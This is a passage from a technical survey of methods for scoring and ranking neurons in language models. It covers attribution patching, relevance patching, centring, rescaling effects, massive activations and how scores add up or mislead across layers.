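RelP and plain attribution patching tie overall. RelP did better on the harder set of science questions (0.15 against 0.18, where lower is better) and worse on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11). RelP's figure is also the best of several variants the researchers tried, so they are too generous in calling it the best-performing method on the benchmark. Neither version of IG improved on the ordinary gradient. For a model like Llama 3.1 and a logit difference, these results are a reason to start with plain attribution patching, the simplest score, and use RelP as a check.

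### Finding and correcting the errors

When researchers use gradients to shortlist neurons for ablation, the most worrying errors are scores that are too low. Ablation will show if a shortlisted neuron's score was too high, but neurons left off the list are never ablated, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues traced these mistakenly low scores to two causes and proposed a fix for each in a method they called AtP*.

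Saturated attention is one cause of error in gradient estimates. The fix for queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights, is to recalculate the weights exactly and use the gradient only for the layers after that.

The other cause, cancellation, affects neurons directly. Neuron B in the example about capitals has a direct effect of 1.5, and later layers cancel 1.4 of it, leaving a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the cancellation by 7 percent, the estimated total falls to 0.002, a fiftieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores. Blocking the layer that cancels a neuron's direct effect reveals that effect. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, this recovered the most important neurons that attribution patching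 had missed. The benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, since a neuron whose effects nearly cancel on one prompt usually doesn't show the same cancellation on another.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes a different change to the attention gradient. Attention weights must sum to 1, so when one weight falls, the others rise and can compensate. The ordinary gradient then almost vanishes even for an influential weight. The proposed method, GIM, modifies the gradient to counteract this. In Zhang and Wang's tests on single attention heads, however, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that its designers wanted to find good circuits, not estimate each component's effect, and a method can do well at one while doing badly at the other.

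Zhang and Wang's own remedy adds the next term of the approximation, which accounts for curvature. If $\delta$ is the change in activation, the estimated change in the outcome becomes

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,\delta + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a^2}\,\delta^2$$

In the saturated example, the correction raises the estimated drop for B from 0.0006 to 0.0022, still far below the true drop of 0.018. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.0157. For neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7 percent, and Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching for these neurons.

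The ratio of the second term to the first is more useful, because a high ratio is a sign that the estimate may be far off. For B the ratio is 2.5, so the curvature term is larger than the slope term. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging those with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

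A more direct approach is to ablate some of the neurons and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample of neurons exactly, taking equal numbers from each part of the ranking, and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, under 2 percent of each layer's neurons, the average error was 17 to 26 percent lower than when they used all 256 on the largest estimates.

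The correction adds the same number to every unchecked score, so it can't change their order or help identify a neuron that the ranking missed. It matters more for totals, because an error of 0.001 logits is negligible for one neuron but adds up to about 14 logits over the 14,336 neurons in one of these layers.

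## Separating activation size from concept strength

Most of the scores so far multiply a neuron's activation by another quantity, so a neuron that is strongly active on every input can outrank one that is active only when the concept is present. In the three-neuron example, neuron A ranks first with a weight-and-activation score of 4, even though its activation is 8 with or without the concept.

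### Subtracting the constant part

Centring corrects this by subtracting a reference value from the activation before multiplying. If the reference is the neuron's activation without the concept, the scores become

$$A: (8-8)\times 0.5 = 0 \qquad B: (2-0)\times 1 = 2 \qquad C: (3-0)\times 1 = 3$$

They add up to 5, which is the difference between the outcome with the concept (9) and without it (4).

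The mean activation over a dataset is often easier to get than a matched input without the concept, but subtracting the mean makes the scores depend on how common the concept is in that dataset. If half the inputs contain it, B's mean is 1 and its score on an input with the concept is 2 − 1 = 1. If 90 percent contain it, B's mean is 1.8 and its score is 0.2. Means computed on French text are therefore a poor baseline for finding French neurons.

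A still contributes 4 logits, so setting it to zero would lower the outcome from 9 to 5. The uncentred scores explain why the outcome is 9 instead of 0, and the centred scores explain why it is 9 instead of 4. The comparison with 4 is usually the relevant one for finding which neurons encode a concept.

### Activations have no fixed unit

Subtracting a reference doesn't make the activations of two neurons comparable. If a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its output weights are divided by the same number, its activation changes but its effect on the rest of the network doesn't. Rescaling neuron A by 10 in this way would give it an activation of 80 and a readout of 0.05. Its gradient would also be a tenth as large, so both activation × readout and activation × gradient would stay the same.

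In a gated MLP, each neuron has two vectors of input weights, and we can rescale only one of them without changing the model's output. The activation is proportional to $w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x}$ (the "up" branch), so we can multiply $w_{\text{in}}$ by 10 and divide $w_{\text{out}}$ by 10. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that rescaling the gate weights the same way does change the output, because Swish isn't proportional to its input. Swish(1) is 0.73, but Swish(10) is 10.0, not 7.3. GELU isn't proportional to its input either, so a plain GELU model such as GPT-2 has no exact rescaling of this kind.

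The table shows what happens to common scores when we multiply a neuron's input weights ($w_{\text{in}}$ only, if it is gated) by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$.

| Score | Change |
|---|---|
| Activation; difference in means; activation × cosine | Multiplied by $c$ |
| Gradient; readout; standardised activation × gradient | Divided by $c$ |
| Standardised difference; AUROC | None |
| Activation × readout; activation × gradient; $\lvert a \rvert \times \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ | None |

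Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much such changes can alter a ranking. Kim rescaled trained models without changing their predictions, then ranked their parts again by the size of the gradient with respect to the weights. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, rescaling the up branch and output weights replaced about two thirds of the top-ranked MLP neurons in the median test. Kim also proved that a suitable choice of scaling factors can produce any ranking. Few people score neurons for a concept by weight gradients, but ranking by raw activation has the same weakness.

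Kim chose these factors deliberately, and training may not produce such large differences by itself. In eight public models, factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired weight matrices in the attention blocks. But Kim notes that some methods for compressing models rescale neighbouring weights in this way, so the neurons in two copies of a model that give the same answers could rank differently by activation. Kim also warns that a score unaffected by rescaling can still be useless, as $\lvert a \rvert \times \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ is for finding French neurons.

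### Neurons that score highly on everything

Some neurons rank near the top on a large share of inputs even when the score is unaffected by rescaling. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and scored every MLP neuron at the last token by the absolute value of activation × gradient, using the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for each prompt, and called a neuron "always on" if it made the top five on more than 20 percent of prompts, compared with the 0.035 percent expected if all 14,336 neurons in a layer were equally likely to make it. They removed 17 always-on neurons from their results.

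Arora and colleagues manually removed 12 neurons from their circuits for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. The Goodfire paper names only four of its 17 neurons, those in the six layers it tested in detail on the choice of words after "an". We can compare the two lists for those layers.

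| Layer | Removed by Arora and colleagues | Removed by Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4786 | 4786 |
| 5 | 7012 | 7012 |
| 8 | None | None |
| 12 | None | 13860 |
| 13 | 4208 | 4208 |
| 14 | None | None |

The other nine neurons on Arora and colleagues' list are 5866 in layer 6, 6673 in layer 7, 4255 in layer 9, 11570 in layer 10, 11321 in layer 11, 1241 in layer 16, 7417 in layer 18, 3972 in layer 20 and 306 in layer 23.

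Three matches among 14,336 neurons per layer are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The two teams used different versions of the model, different prompts and different scores (Arora and colleagues used RelP), so the neurons' high scores probably reflect something in the model rather than a quirk of one method. Checking whether these neurons rank near the top is therefore a useful test for other methods of scoring neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

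Removing a neuron from a ranking does not switch it off. When Shilov and colleagues tested whether a small group of neurons could preserve a prediction by itself, they ablated the other MLP neurons in the same layers but left the always-on ones active. Their results therefore show that a group is sufficient together with the always-on neurons, which may contribute substantially to preserving the prediction.

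An exclusion list can also remove neurons that do encode the concept. The Goodfire prompts came mostly from English web pages, English Wikipedia and mathematical text. A neuron that promotes English words could easily rank in the top five on a fifth of such prompts and so be excluded, although it would be a strong candidate in a comparison of English and French. Centring on French inputs would keep this neuron and still give a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active in both languages. Exclusion lists make more sense when no suitable comparison inputs exist, as in Arora and colleagues' tests with a reference of zero.

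### Massive activations

Massive activations are unusually large entries of the residual stream that a few neurons produce. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that two entries in LLaMA2-7B reach about 2,560 and −1,510, while a typical entry has a size of about 0.2. These two entries become this large only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, whatever the text is about.

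Setting these values to zero in the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69.0 to 36.8 percent. Setting them to their means instead left accuracy at 68.9 percent, and setting the same number of typical entries to zero made no difference. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary, so they carry almost no information about the text. A researcher who used zero as the reference would rank them among the most important numbers in the network, while one who used the mean would find almost no effect.

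Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, and found that a few late blocks cancel them by adding roughly opposite values. They also found that changing the architecture can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. A model that has learned to rely on these activations can still break when they are removed, so this finding is consistent with the earlier result.

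In Llama-3.2-1B, massive activations come essentially from a single neuron. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, fed the model random token sequences and examined the MLP block in the second layer, where the massive activations first appear. In one sequence, entry 894 of the block's input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in magnitude. They then gave the block random vectors as input. It produced massive activations when the largest value was in entry 894, but not when it was in either of two other entries. They calculated from the weights that when entry 894 is very large, neuron 1417 determines almost the whole output of the block.

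The formula for a gated neuron shows how a moderate input can become an enormous activation. Let $x$ be the value of the dominant entry, and $g$ and $u$ the neuron's gate and up weights for it. If $gx$ is large and positive, then

$$a \approx \text{Swish}(g x)\,(u x) \approx g\,u\,x^2$$

so doubling $x$ makes the activation four times as large. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had also derived a quadratic, but by assuming that Swish leaves its inputs almost unchanged for the block as a whole. Mao and colleagues found that this was roughly true in only one of six models they examined. Either way, an MLP neuron can take an extreme value at a particular token for reasons that have nothing to do with what the text is about.

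A single token with a very large activation can dominate an average. If a neuron's activation is 400 at the first token of a text and zero at the other 99, its average is 4. Subtracting this average would leave 396 at the first token and −4 at the others. Leaving out the first token, and any delimiters with the same problem, is safer before computing either the score or the mean. If the first token is of interest, it needs its own mean.

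The cancellation in late layers can also distort weight-and-activation scores for a prediction made right after an affected token. If the massive value is 2,560 and the concept direction has an entry of 0.01 in the same dimension, the early neurons that wrote the value get a combined score of about 26 logits, and the late neurons that cancel it get about −26. Both figures are before dividing by the normalisation.

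### Firing rates and maximum values

Some researchers ignore the size of an activation and count how often it is positive. Firing on 95 percent of French tokens is no evidence that a neuron encodes French if it also fires on 95 percent of all other tokens. The same problem affects claims that neurons work together. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the example of two independent neurons that each fire on 95 percent of tokens. They fire together on 90.25 percent of tokens and at least one fires on 99.75 percent, so their overlap (the first percentage divided by the second) is about 0.90.

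When Shilov and colleagues linked neurons that often made the top five together, they had to correct for how often each neuron did so on its own. Two unrelated neurons that each make the top five on 20 percent of ten million prompts would appear there together on about 400,000 of them by chance. Shilov and colleagues therefore linked two neurons only if the pair appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

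Yamamoto and colleagues raise two further objections to firing rates. A gated neuron can have a large effect through a negative activation, but a firing rate counts this as not firing. Concepts also differ in how much of a text they cover. Every token of a French text is in French, but only a few words in a text about Korean food may relate to Korea.

Their own method takes the maximum of activation × gradient over all tokens in a prompt, which picks up brief responses but ignores the scores at other tokens. Suppose a neuron's score is 1 at one token and −5 at another. The maximum is 1, but the sum is −4, which implies that ablating the neuron at both tokens would make the answer more likely. The sum is the better estimate if the neuron will be ablated at every token.

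Taking the maximum of raw activations is worse. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that a fixed set of hidden units in layer 2 of Llama-3.2-3B takes massive values at the first token and certain others, all of which attract an unusually large share of attention. The maximum for these units would come from these few tokens on almost every prompt and hide any smaller response to the concept elsewhere.

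Yamamoto and colleagues corrected their scores in two ways besides the filter for country names. They ran the same multiple-choice test with the questions deleted, leaving only the instructions and answer options, and subtracted each neuron's score on this control set. This removes neurons that help with the format of the test. To find neurons for one country, they also dropped any neuron whose score for that country was less than half a standard deviation above the mean of its scores for all 16 countries. This second filter is lenient, because a neuron whose scores differed between countries only by normally distributed noise would still pass for about five of the 16.

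### A comparison of eight scores

Shilov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether activation size helps or hurts by trying eight scores in the same search for groups of neurons that work together. For each score, they picked the top five neurons per layer on about a million prompts, then used an algorithm to group neurons that were picked together unusually often.

They then tested the groups on 852,263 other prompts. A group explained a prompt if ablating it changed the model's prediction substantially, and if keeping it while ablating nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed the prediction very little. Ablating the group together with those other neurons also had to change the prediction substantially, because otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the best 10,000 groups explained. All scores use absolute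 values.

| Score | Prompts explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94 |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04 |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token in the text | 8.88 |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74 |
| Gradient alone, for the top prediction | 6.31 |
| Activation × length of output weights | 2.74 |
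| Activation alone | 2.72 |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53 |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91 |

The three scores without a gradient did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. The researchers made the shuffled groups by taking the successful groups from the best method and swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore still contained neurons that activation × gradient had selected, which makes them a harder baseline than randomly picked neurons. Even so, the result is a strong argument against using activation size alone to find neurons that affect predictions.

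For the gradient-based scores, by contrast, the size of the activation seems to contain useful information, since multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage from 6.31 to 9.94 percent. But multiplying also makes the score independent of the unit in which the activation is measured. Llama's neurons are gated, so the gradient alone depends on how the model happens to divide the scale between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$. The experiment can't separate the benefit of including size from the benefit of cancelling this arbitrary scale.

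The drop from 9.94 to 9.04 is also hard to interpret as evidence against centring. Standardising subtracts the mean, which changes the reference value, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which brings back the problem with units. All the tests also set neurons to zero, which favours a score that estimates the effect of doing so. A centred activation multiplied by the gradient, without dividing by the standard deviation, would have been a more informative comparison, but it wasn't among the eight.

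The scores measured a neuron's effect on whatever the model was about to predict, rather than its relation to a specific concept, and the experiment counted how many prompts the resulting groups could explain. Only one score used output weights, and it used their length but not their direction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a score combining weights and activations would have done if it had targeted a concept.

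A smaller test in the same paper used neurons with a known function. Feucht and colleagues had already identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by their average activation × gradient on such questions. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 relevant ones for weekdays. This supports using the score to shortlist neurons, although the top 40 for plain addition missed 11 of the 28.

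### When size is a real effect

One reason to keep size in a score is that a large activation can have a large effect, and standardising removes this information. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 8.02 with the concept and 8.00 without it, and its standard deviation within each set is 0.005. The standardised difference is 4, so the neuron would be an excellent detector. But with a readout of 0.5, the difference in average activation amounts to 0.01 logits, compared with 3 logits for neuron C.

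Standardising the finished score has a less obvious problem. Let $r$ be the neuron's readout, and suppose the normalisation divisor is the same on every input. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation, then the score $a \times r$ has mean $\mu r$ and standard deviation $\sigma \lvert r \rvert$, so

$$\frac{a r - \mu r}{\sigma\,\lvert r \rvert} = \text{sign}(r) \times \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

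Standardising weight-and-activation scores separately for each neuron cancels everything about the output weights except their sign. The scores then rank neurons by how they respond to the concept, not by how much they contribute to the output. This ranking can be used to check whether a neuron reacts reliably to the concept, but a ranking by effect should use the centred scores in logits.

Arora and colleagues combined RelP with AUROC to study how Llama adds two numbers below 100. They computed each neuron's RelP score on all 10,000 sums, then used AUROC to measure how well that score separated sums ending in a given digit from the rest. Neuron 11237 in layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.998 for the digit 2, and its average RelP score on all other sums was close to zero. As a control, they repeated the search using remainders after division by numbers such as 3 and 7, which should play no role in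 decimal addition, and the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a neuron's contribution is mostly specific to the concept. Neuron 10556 in layer 26 had an AUROC of 0.81 for sums ending in 0, but its average score was negative for these sums and about 1.6 times as negative for the others. So most of its effect on sums ending in 0 is the same push against the outcome that it makes on other sums. Reporting both averages alongside the AUROC makes this visible.

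Activation size also matters within a single neuron. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image in a standard test set. Then they sorted the images by the neuron's activation.

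| Images that activate the unit most | Share of the unit's total effect (%) | Effect per image, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.5 | 1.5 |

An image in the top 0.2 percent by activation has 7.6 times the effect of an average one, so a larger activation tends to mean a larger effect. But these images are so rare that they account for only 1.5 percent of the total effect. More than two thirds of it comes from images outside the top 10 percent. The effect is more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10 percent of images account for 39 percent.

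These numbers may overstate the importance of low activations, because the researchers added up absolute changes, so small improvements on some images and small losses on others don't cancel out. They also come from an image model and measure its general performance, not its behaviour on a concept. Still, they are a good reason not to score a neuron only by its highest activations. One unit in the network's last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the top images would have missed its response to dogs.

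## Adding and comparing scores across layers

Models usually spread their processing of a concept over many layers. Whether it makes sense to add up the scores of all the neurons involved, or to compare the total for layer 5 with the total for layer 25, depends on what the scores measure. Direct effects add up across layers, but total effects generally don't, because a neuron's total effect includes what it does through later neurons. Adding total effects therefore counts some of the same effects again in the later neurons' scores.

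### Counting the same path twice

In the three-neuron example, A and B are in layer 1, and C is in layer 2 with B as its only input. The outcome is 9 when the concept is present.

| Neuron | Layer | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | | 9 | 12 |

The direct effects are the neurons' weight-and-activation scores, so they add up to the outcome by construction. The total effects add up to 3 logits more than the outcome, because the 3 logits that B produces by activating C count towards both B's score and C's.

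The same thing happens in a network of any size. Let $r_i$ be neuron $i$'s readout, $g_i$ the gradient of the outcome with respect to its activation, and $V_{ij}$ the amount by which one unit of neuron $i$ directly raises a later neuron $j$. If we treat the network as linear and leave out attention, then

$$\underbrace{a_i g_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{a_i r_i}_{\text{direct}} + \sum_{j} a_i V_{ij}\, g_j$$

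When we add up the total effects of all neurons, the direct terms sum to the outcome and the remaining terms are surplus. In the example, the only surplus term is from B to C, 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3. The sum counts a path through $k$ neurons $k$ times. If one neuron in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers only passed a signal to the next, and the last one turned it into 1 logit, their total effects would add up to 32 logits.

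In a real model, the neurons' direct effects make up only part of the outcome, because the token's encoding, the attention blocks and the constant terms also contribute.

Neither sum reliably predicts what happens when we set several neurons to zero together.

| Neurons set to zero | Sum of direct effects | Sum of total effects | Actual fall in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 9 | 9 |
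| A and C | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B and C | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The direct effects of A and B add up to less than the effect of removing both, because C can't activate without B and its contribution is lost too. The total effects of B and C add up to more than the effect of removing both, because the sum counts C's contribution twice. In a linear network, the sum of direct effects is correct if no neuron outside the set depends on a neuron in it, and the sum of total effects is correct if no path runs through two neurons in the set.

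Neurons in the same MLP block can't affect each other, so adding their total effects doesn't count any path twice. The sum can still be wrong if the neurons' outputs interact in a later nonlinear unit. In the earlier example of a gated neuron whose factors are 3 and 2, removing both upstream neurons lowers the product by 6, but their separate effects add up to 12.

### Complete cuts through the network

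Relevance patching (RelP) is designed to produce scores that add up to the outcome, but only at a complete cut, a set of quantities that every path from the input to the outcome crosses exactly once. The residual stream at all token positions just before layer 5 is a complete cut, and so is the stream just before layer 6. The rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adopted conserve the total from layer to layer, so the scores at each cut add up to the full outcome. Adding the scores from both cuts therefore gives twice the outcome, and adding the scores from the inputs of all 32 layers would give 32 times the outcome.

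A layer's neurons don't form a complete cut, because the residual stream carries information past them. In the three-neuron example, the total effects in layer 2 sum to only 3, because the 6 logits that A and B write directly don't pass through C. To complete the cut, we have to include those 6 logits. The total effects in layer 1 sum to the full 9 only because the example has no token encoding or attention output that could bypass the layer.

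The same condition applies to conductance, the extension of integrated gradients to hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proves that the conductances in any single hidden layer add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the actual input. The proof uses the chain rule to split each input's effect into one term per neuron in the layer. These terms add up to the whole effect only if the input has no route to the output that bypasses those neurons. This held for the two networks the paper tested, an image classifier and a text classifier without residual streams. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the result for all neurons in a layer, but in a transformer we also have to count the residual stream that bypasses them. In the three-neuron example, moving from an input without the concept to one with it raises the outcome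 by 5 logits. The conductances in layer 1 are 0 for A and 5 for B. In layer 2, C's conductance is 3, and the other 2 logits go straight from B to the output.

Additivity also doesn't guarantee that a score predicts the effect of an ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated filters (groups of image-classifier units that share weights) one at a time. The effects had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation × gradient, which doesn't conserve the total. They think the test favours activation × gradient, because ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. They tested only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 images, so the correlations may not hold for filters in general.

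### When later layers erase what earlier ones wrote

Direct effects add up correctly across layers, but they can be misleading when we compare layers. If one layer writes a vector and a later layer removes it, the two layers get large scores of opposite sign, even though the vector contributes little to the prediction.

Janiak and colleagues measured this in GELU-4L, the four-layer model in which six attention heads in the third layer remove most of what one head in the first layer writes. To find out how much of the first head's output $b$ was still in the residual stream $x$ at each later point, they computed the projection ratio:

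$$\text{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. Across 300 random samples of the model's training text, the median ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer. The third layer's attention block then reduced it to 0.12.

The third-layer heads might have been writing in the opposite direction for unrelated reasons. To rule this out, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the stream only where the six heads read the information they copy. The median ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention block, so most of the erasure depends on the heads reading the vector they remove.

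The researchers also measured how the erasure affects direct logit attribution on 30 random samples of text. At each token, they calculated how much the first head contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. They did the same for the third-layer heads, using only the part of their output that came from reading the first head's vector. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the later heads removed an average of about 0.61 logits for every logit the first head added. This result is better evidence of how common the problem is than examples such as "top" and "bottom", because the researchers chose those words for having unembedding vectors that lined up with the head's output.

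Suppose an early component writes +2 logits and later components write −1.8, cancelling most of it. The signed sum, 0.2, is the correct net contribution. But a chart of scores by layer would make the early layer appear to promote the concept and the later layers appear to oppose it, and adding absolute values would give 3.8.

Computing the projection ratio for a suspect early component takes only one ordinary run per prompt, but the ratio is harder to interpret for a single neuron than for an attention head. A neuron's output vector is short, and many other neurons write in overlapping directions, so its ratio may be far from 1 before anything has been erased.

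Larger models show signs of erasure too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream it was added to. The two mostly agreed in a short early phase. In the rest of the first half, layer outputs tended to point against the stream, which suggests that the layers were removing information. Around the middle, the layers began to reinforce what was already there.

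Gerstner and Schütze found nearly the reverse pattern when they compared neurons' input and output weights, with late neurons tending to remove the direction they detect. Both results can be right, because Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's weights with each other, while the other study compared a layer's whole output with the whole stream. But the results don't show at which depth erasure distorts neuron scores the most.

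Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much of a newly added vector's direction remains at the output of a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. A vector written before the second layer kept a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The dot product of a neuron's output weights with the concept direction is therefore a better guide to what reaches the output when the neuron is in a late layer than when it is in an early one.

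### Differences in scale and format

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it almost five times as large.

This growth weakens an early neuron's influence on later layers, because each of them reads a normalised version of the stream. A vector that made up 5 percent of the stream's length at layer 5 would make up only about 1 percent at layer 41. Direct effects on the final logits don't favour later neurons in this way, because the last normalisation divides every neuron's contribution by the same number. But to change the stream by the same percentage, a neuron at layer 41 has to write a vector five times as long as one at layer 5. If the two vectors are equally well aligned with the concept direction, the later neuron's direct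 effect will also be five times as large. A ranking of all neurons by direct effect can therefore favour late layers.

The strength of this tendency depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly but the layers' outputs did not grow in proportion. The size of a layer's output relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. A correction factor based on GPT-2 XL would be wrong for this model, so correcting for growth requires measuring it in the model being studied.

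The final normalisation also makes each layer's score depend on the other layers, because its divisor depends on every component's output. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating the divisor as fixed on each input, which makes the contributions add up, but the divisor still varies between inputs. Early layers can therefore appear less important on prompts where the last layer's output is larger. Dividing each score by the total for the same prompt removes this problem, unless the total is close to zero.

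Early layers may also encode information in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't convert into the right words. The logit lens can check this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream partway through the model, skipping the later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the lens's top five words began to match the model's final top five only from about the middle layer. A neuron in layer 10 could therefore write a clear signal for French and still have a direct effect of nearly zero on French words.

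Oskin shows that the choice of format can matter a lot when one component passes information to another in the middle of a model. The correlation between the first component's output and the second component's input was −0.02 when the output was described through the unembedding and the input in terms of the second component's layer. It rose to 0.28 when both were described in terms of the second component's layer. This is still weak, but it beat a random control of the same size in 76 percent of cases. It is therefore better to score an early neuron with the input weights of the later neuron that reads it than with the unembedding vector of a word.

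The direct effect's share of a neuron's total effect also varies with depth. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of later layers changed relatively little, although layers in the second half mattered as much to the model's predictions as earlier ones. A late neuron's direct effect should therefore be fairly close to its total effect, while an early neuron may act almost entirely through later layers.

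High direct scores in late layers can still reflect a real difference. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looked for attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when finding it requires interpreting the wording. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the answer's logit, comparing what it copied from the relevant passage with what it copied from the rest of the text. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, so they checked whether the method was biased.

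A test in Gemma-3-27B replaced the plain unembedding with a tuned lens, which uses a trained translation for each layer to correct for differences in format. Tests in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B used activation patching. The important heads were still concentrated in late layers in all three models, but patching and the direct score agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The direct score was therefore much better at finding which layers contain the important heads than at identifying the most important heads.

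### Allowing or blocking indirect paths

Gradient scores measure total effects unless we change how the gradient is computed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) discusses this problem for connections between pairs of components. The ordinary gradient of a later component with respect to an earlier one includes effects through every route between them. We can isolate the direct effect by blocking the gradient at the components in between. Looking only at neighbouring layers would miss direct effects that skip many layers through the residual stream.

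Arora and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how much of the outcome passes along a connection by multiplying the target neuron's score by the fraction of the target's activation that comes from the source neuron. In the three-neuron example, B supplies all of C's activation and C's score is 3, so the connection carries 3 logits, which the sum of total effects counts twice.

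If B also affected C through another neuron, X, the total effect of B on C would include that route. Adding the connections from B to X and from X to C would then count that route twice. Blocking the gradient at X leaves only the direct connection from B to C.

They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for subject-verb agreement and scored the connections between them in three ways: RelP with the gradient blocked at intermediate MLP blocks, RelP without blocking, and integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept only the strongest connections and dropped any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. RelP with blocking outperformed the other two methods, needing only about 10 percent of the candidate connections to preserve over 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb.

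The resulting circuit is fairly large, with roughly 100,000 connections according to the paper. That number doesn't quite fit the 10 percent figure, since 1,000 neurons form at most 499,500 pairs, and a tenth of that is about 50,000. The experiment compares ways of scoring connections, so it doesn't show that blocking is also better for scoring the neurons themselves, and Arora and colleagues used it only for connections.

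Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, applied the same blocking to neuron scores in Pythia-1B. They studied sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", where the verb that follows has to agree with "key". When they scored a neuron, they blocked the gradient at all the other MLP blocks, so the score is "direct" in that it excludes routes through other MLP neurons. But they let the gradient flow through attention, so a neuron at the subject could still get a score for a verb several words later.

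They see no clearly unbiased option. Blocking gives too little weight to neurons that rely on later MLP blocks to process what they write. Without blocking, an early neuron and a later one can both get credit for the same effect. In the three-neuron example, blocking would move B from first place back to last.

For Pythia-1B, the rankings with and without blocking shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. This result is more informative about the ranking without blocking, because the researchers had used the one with blocking to pick most of their candidates.

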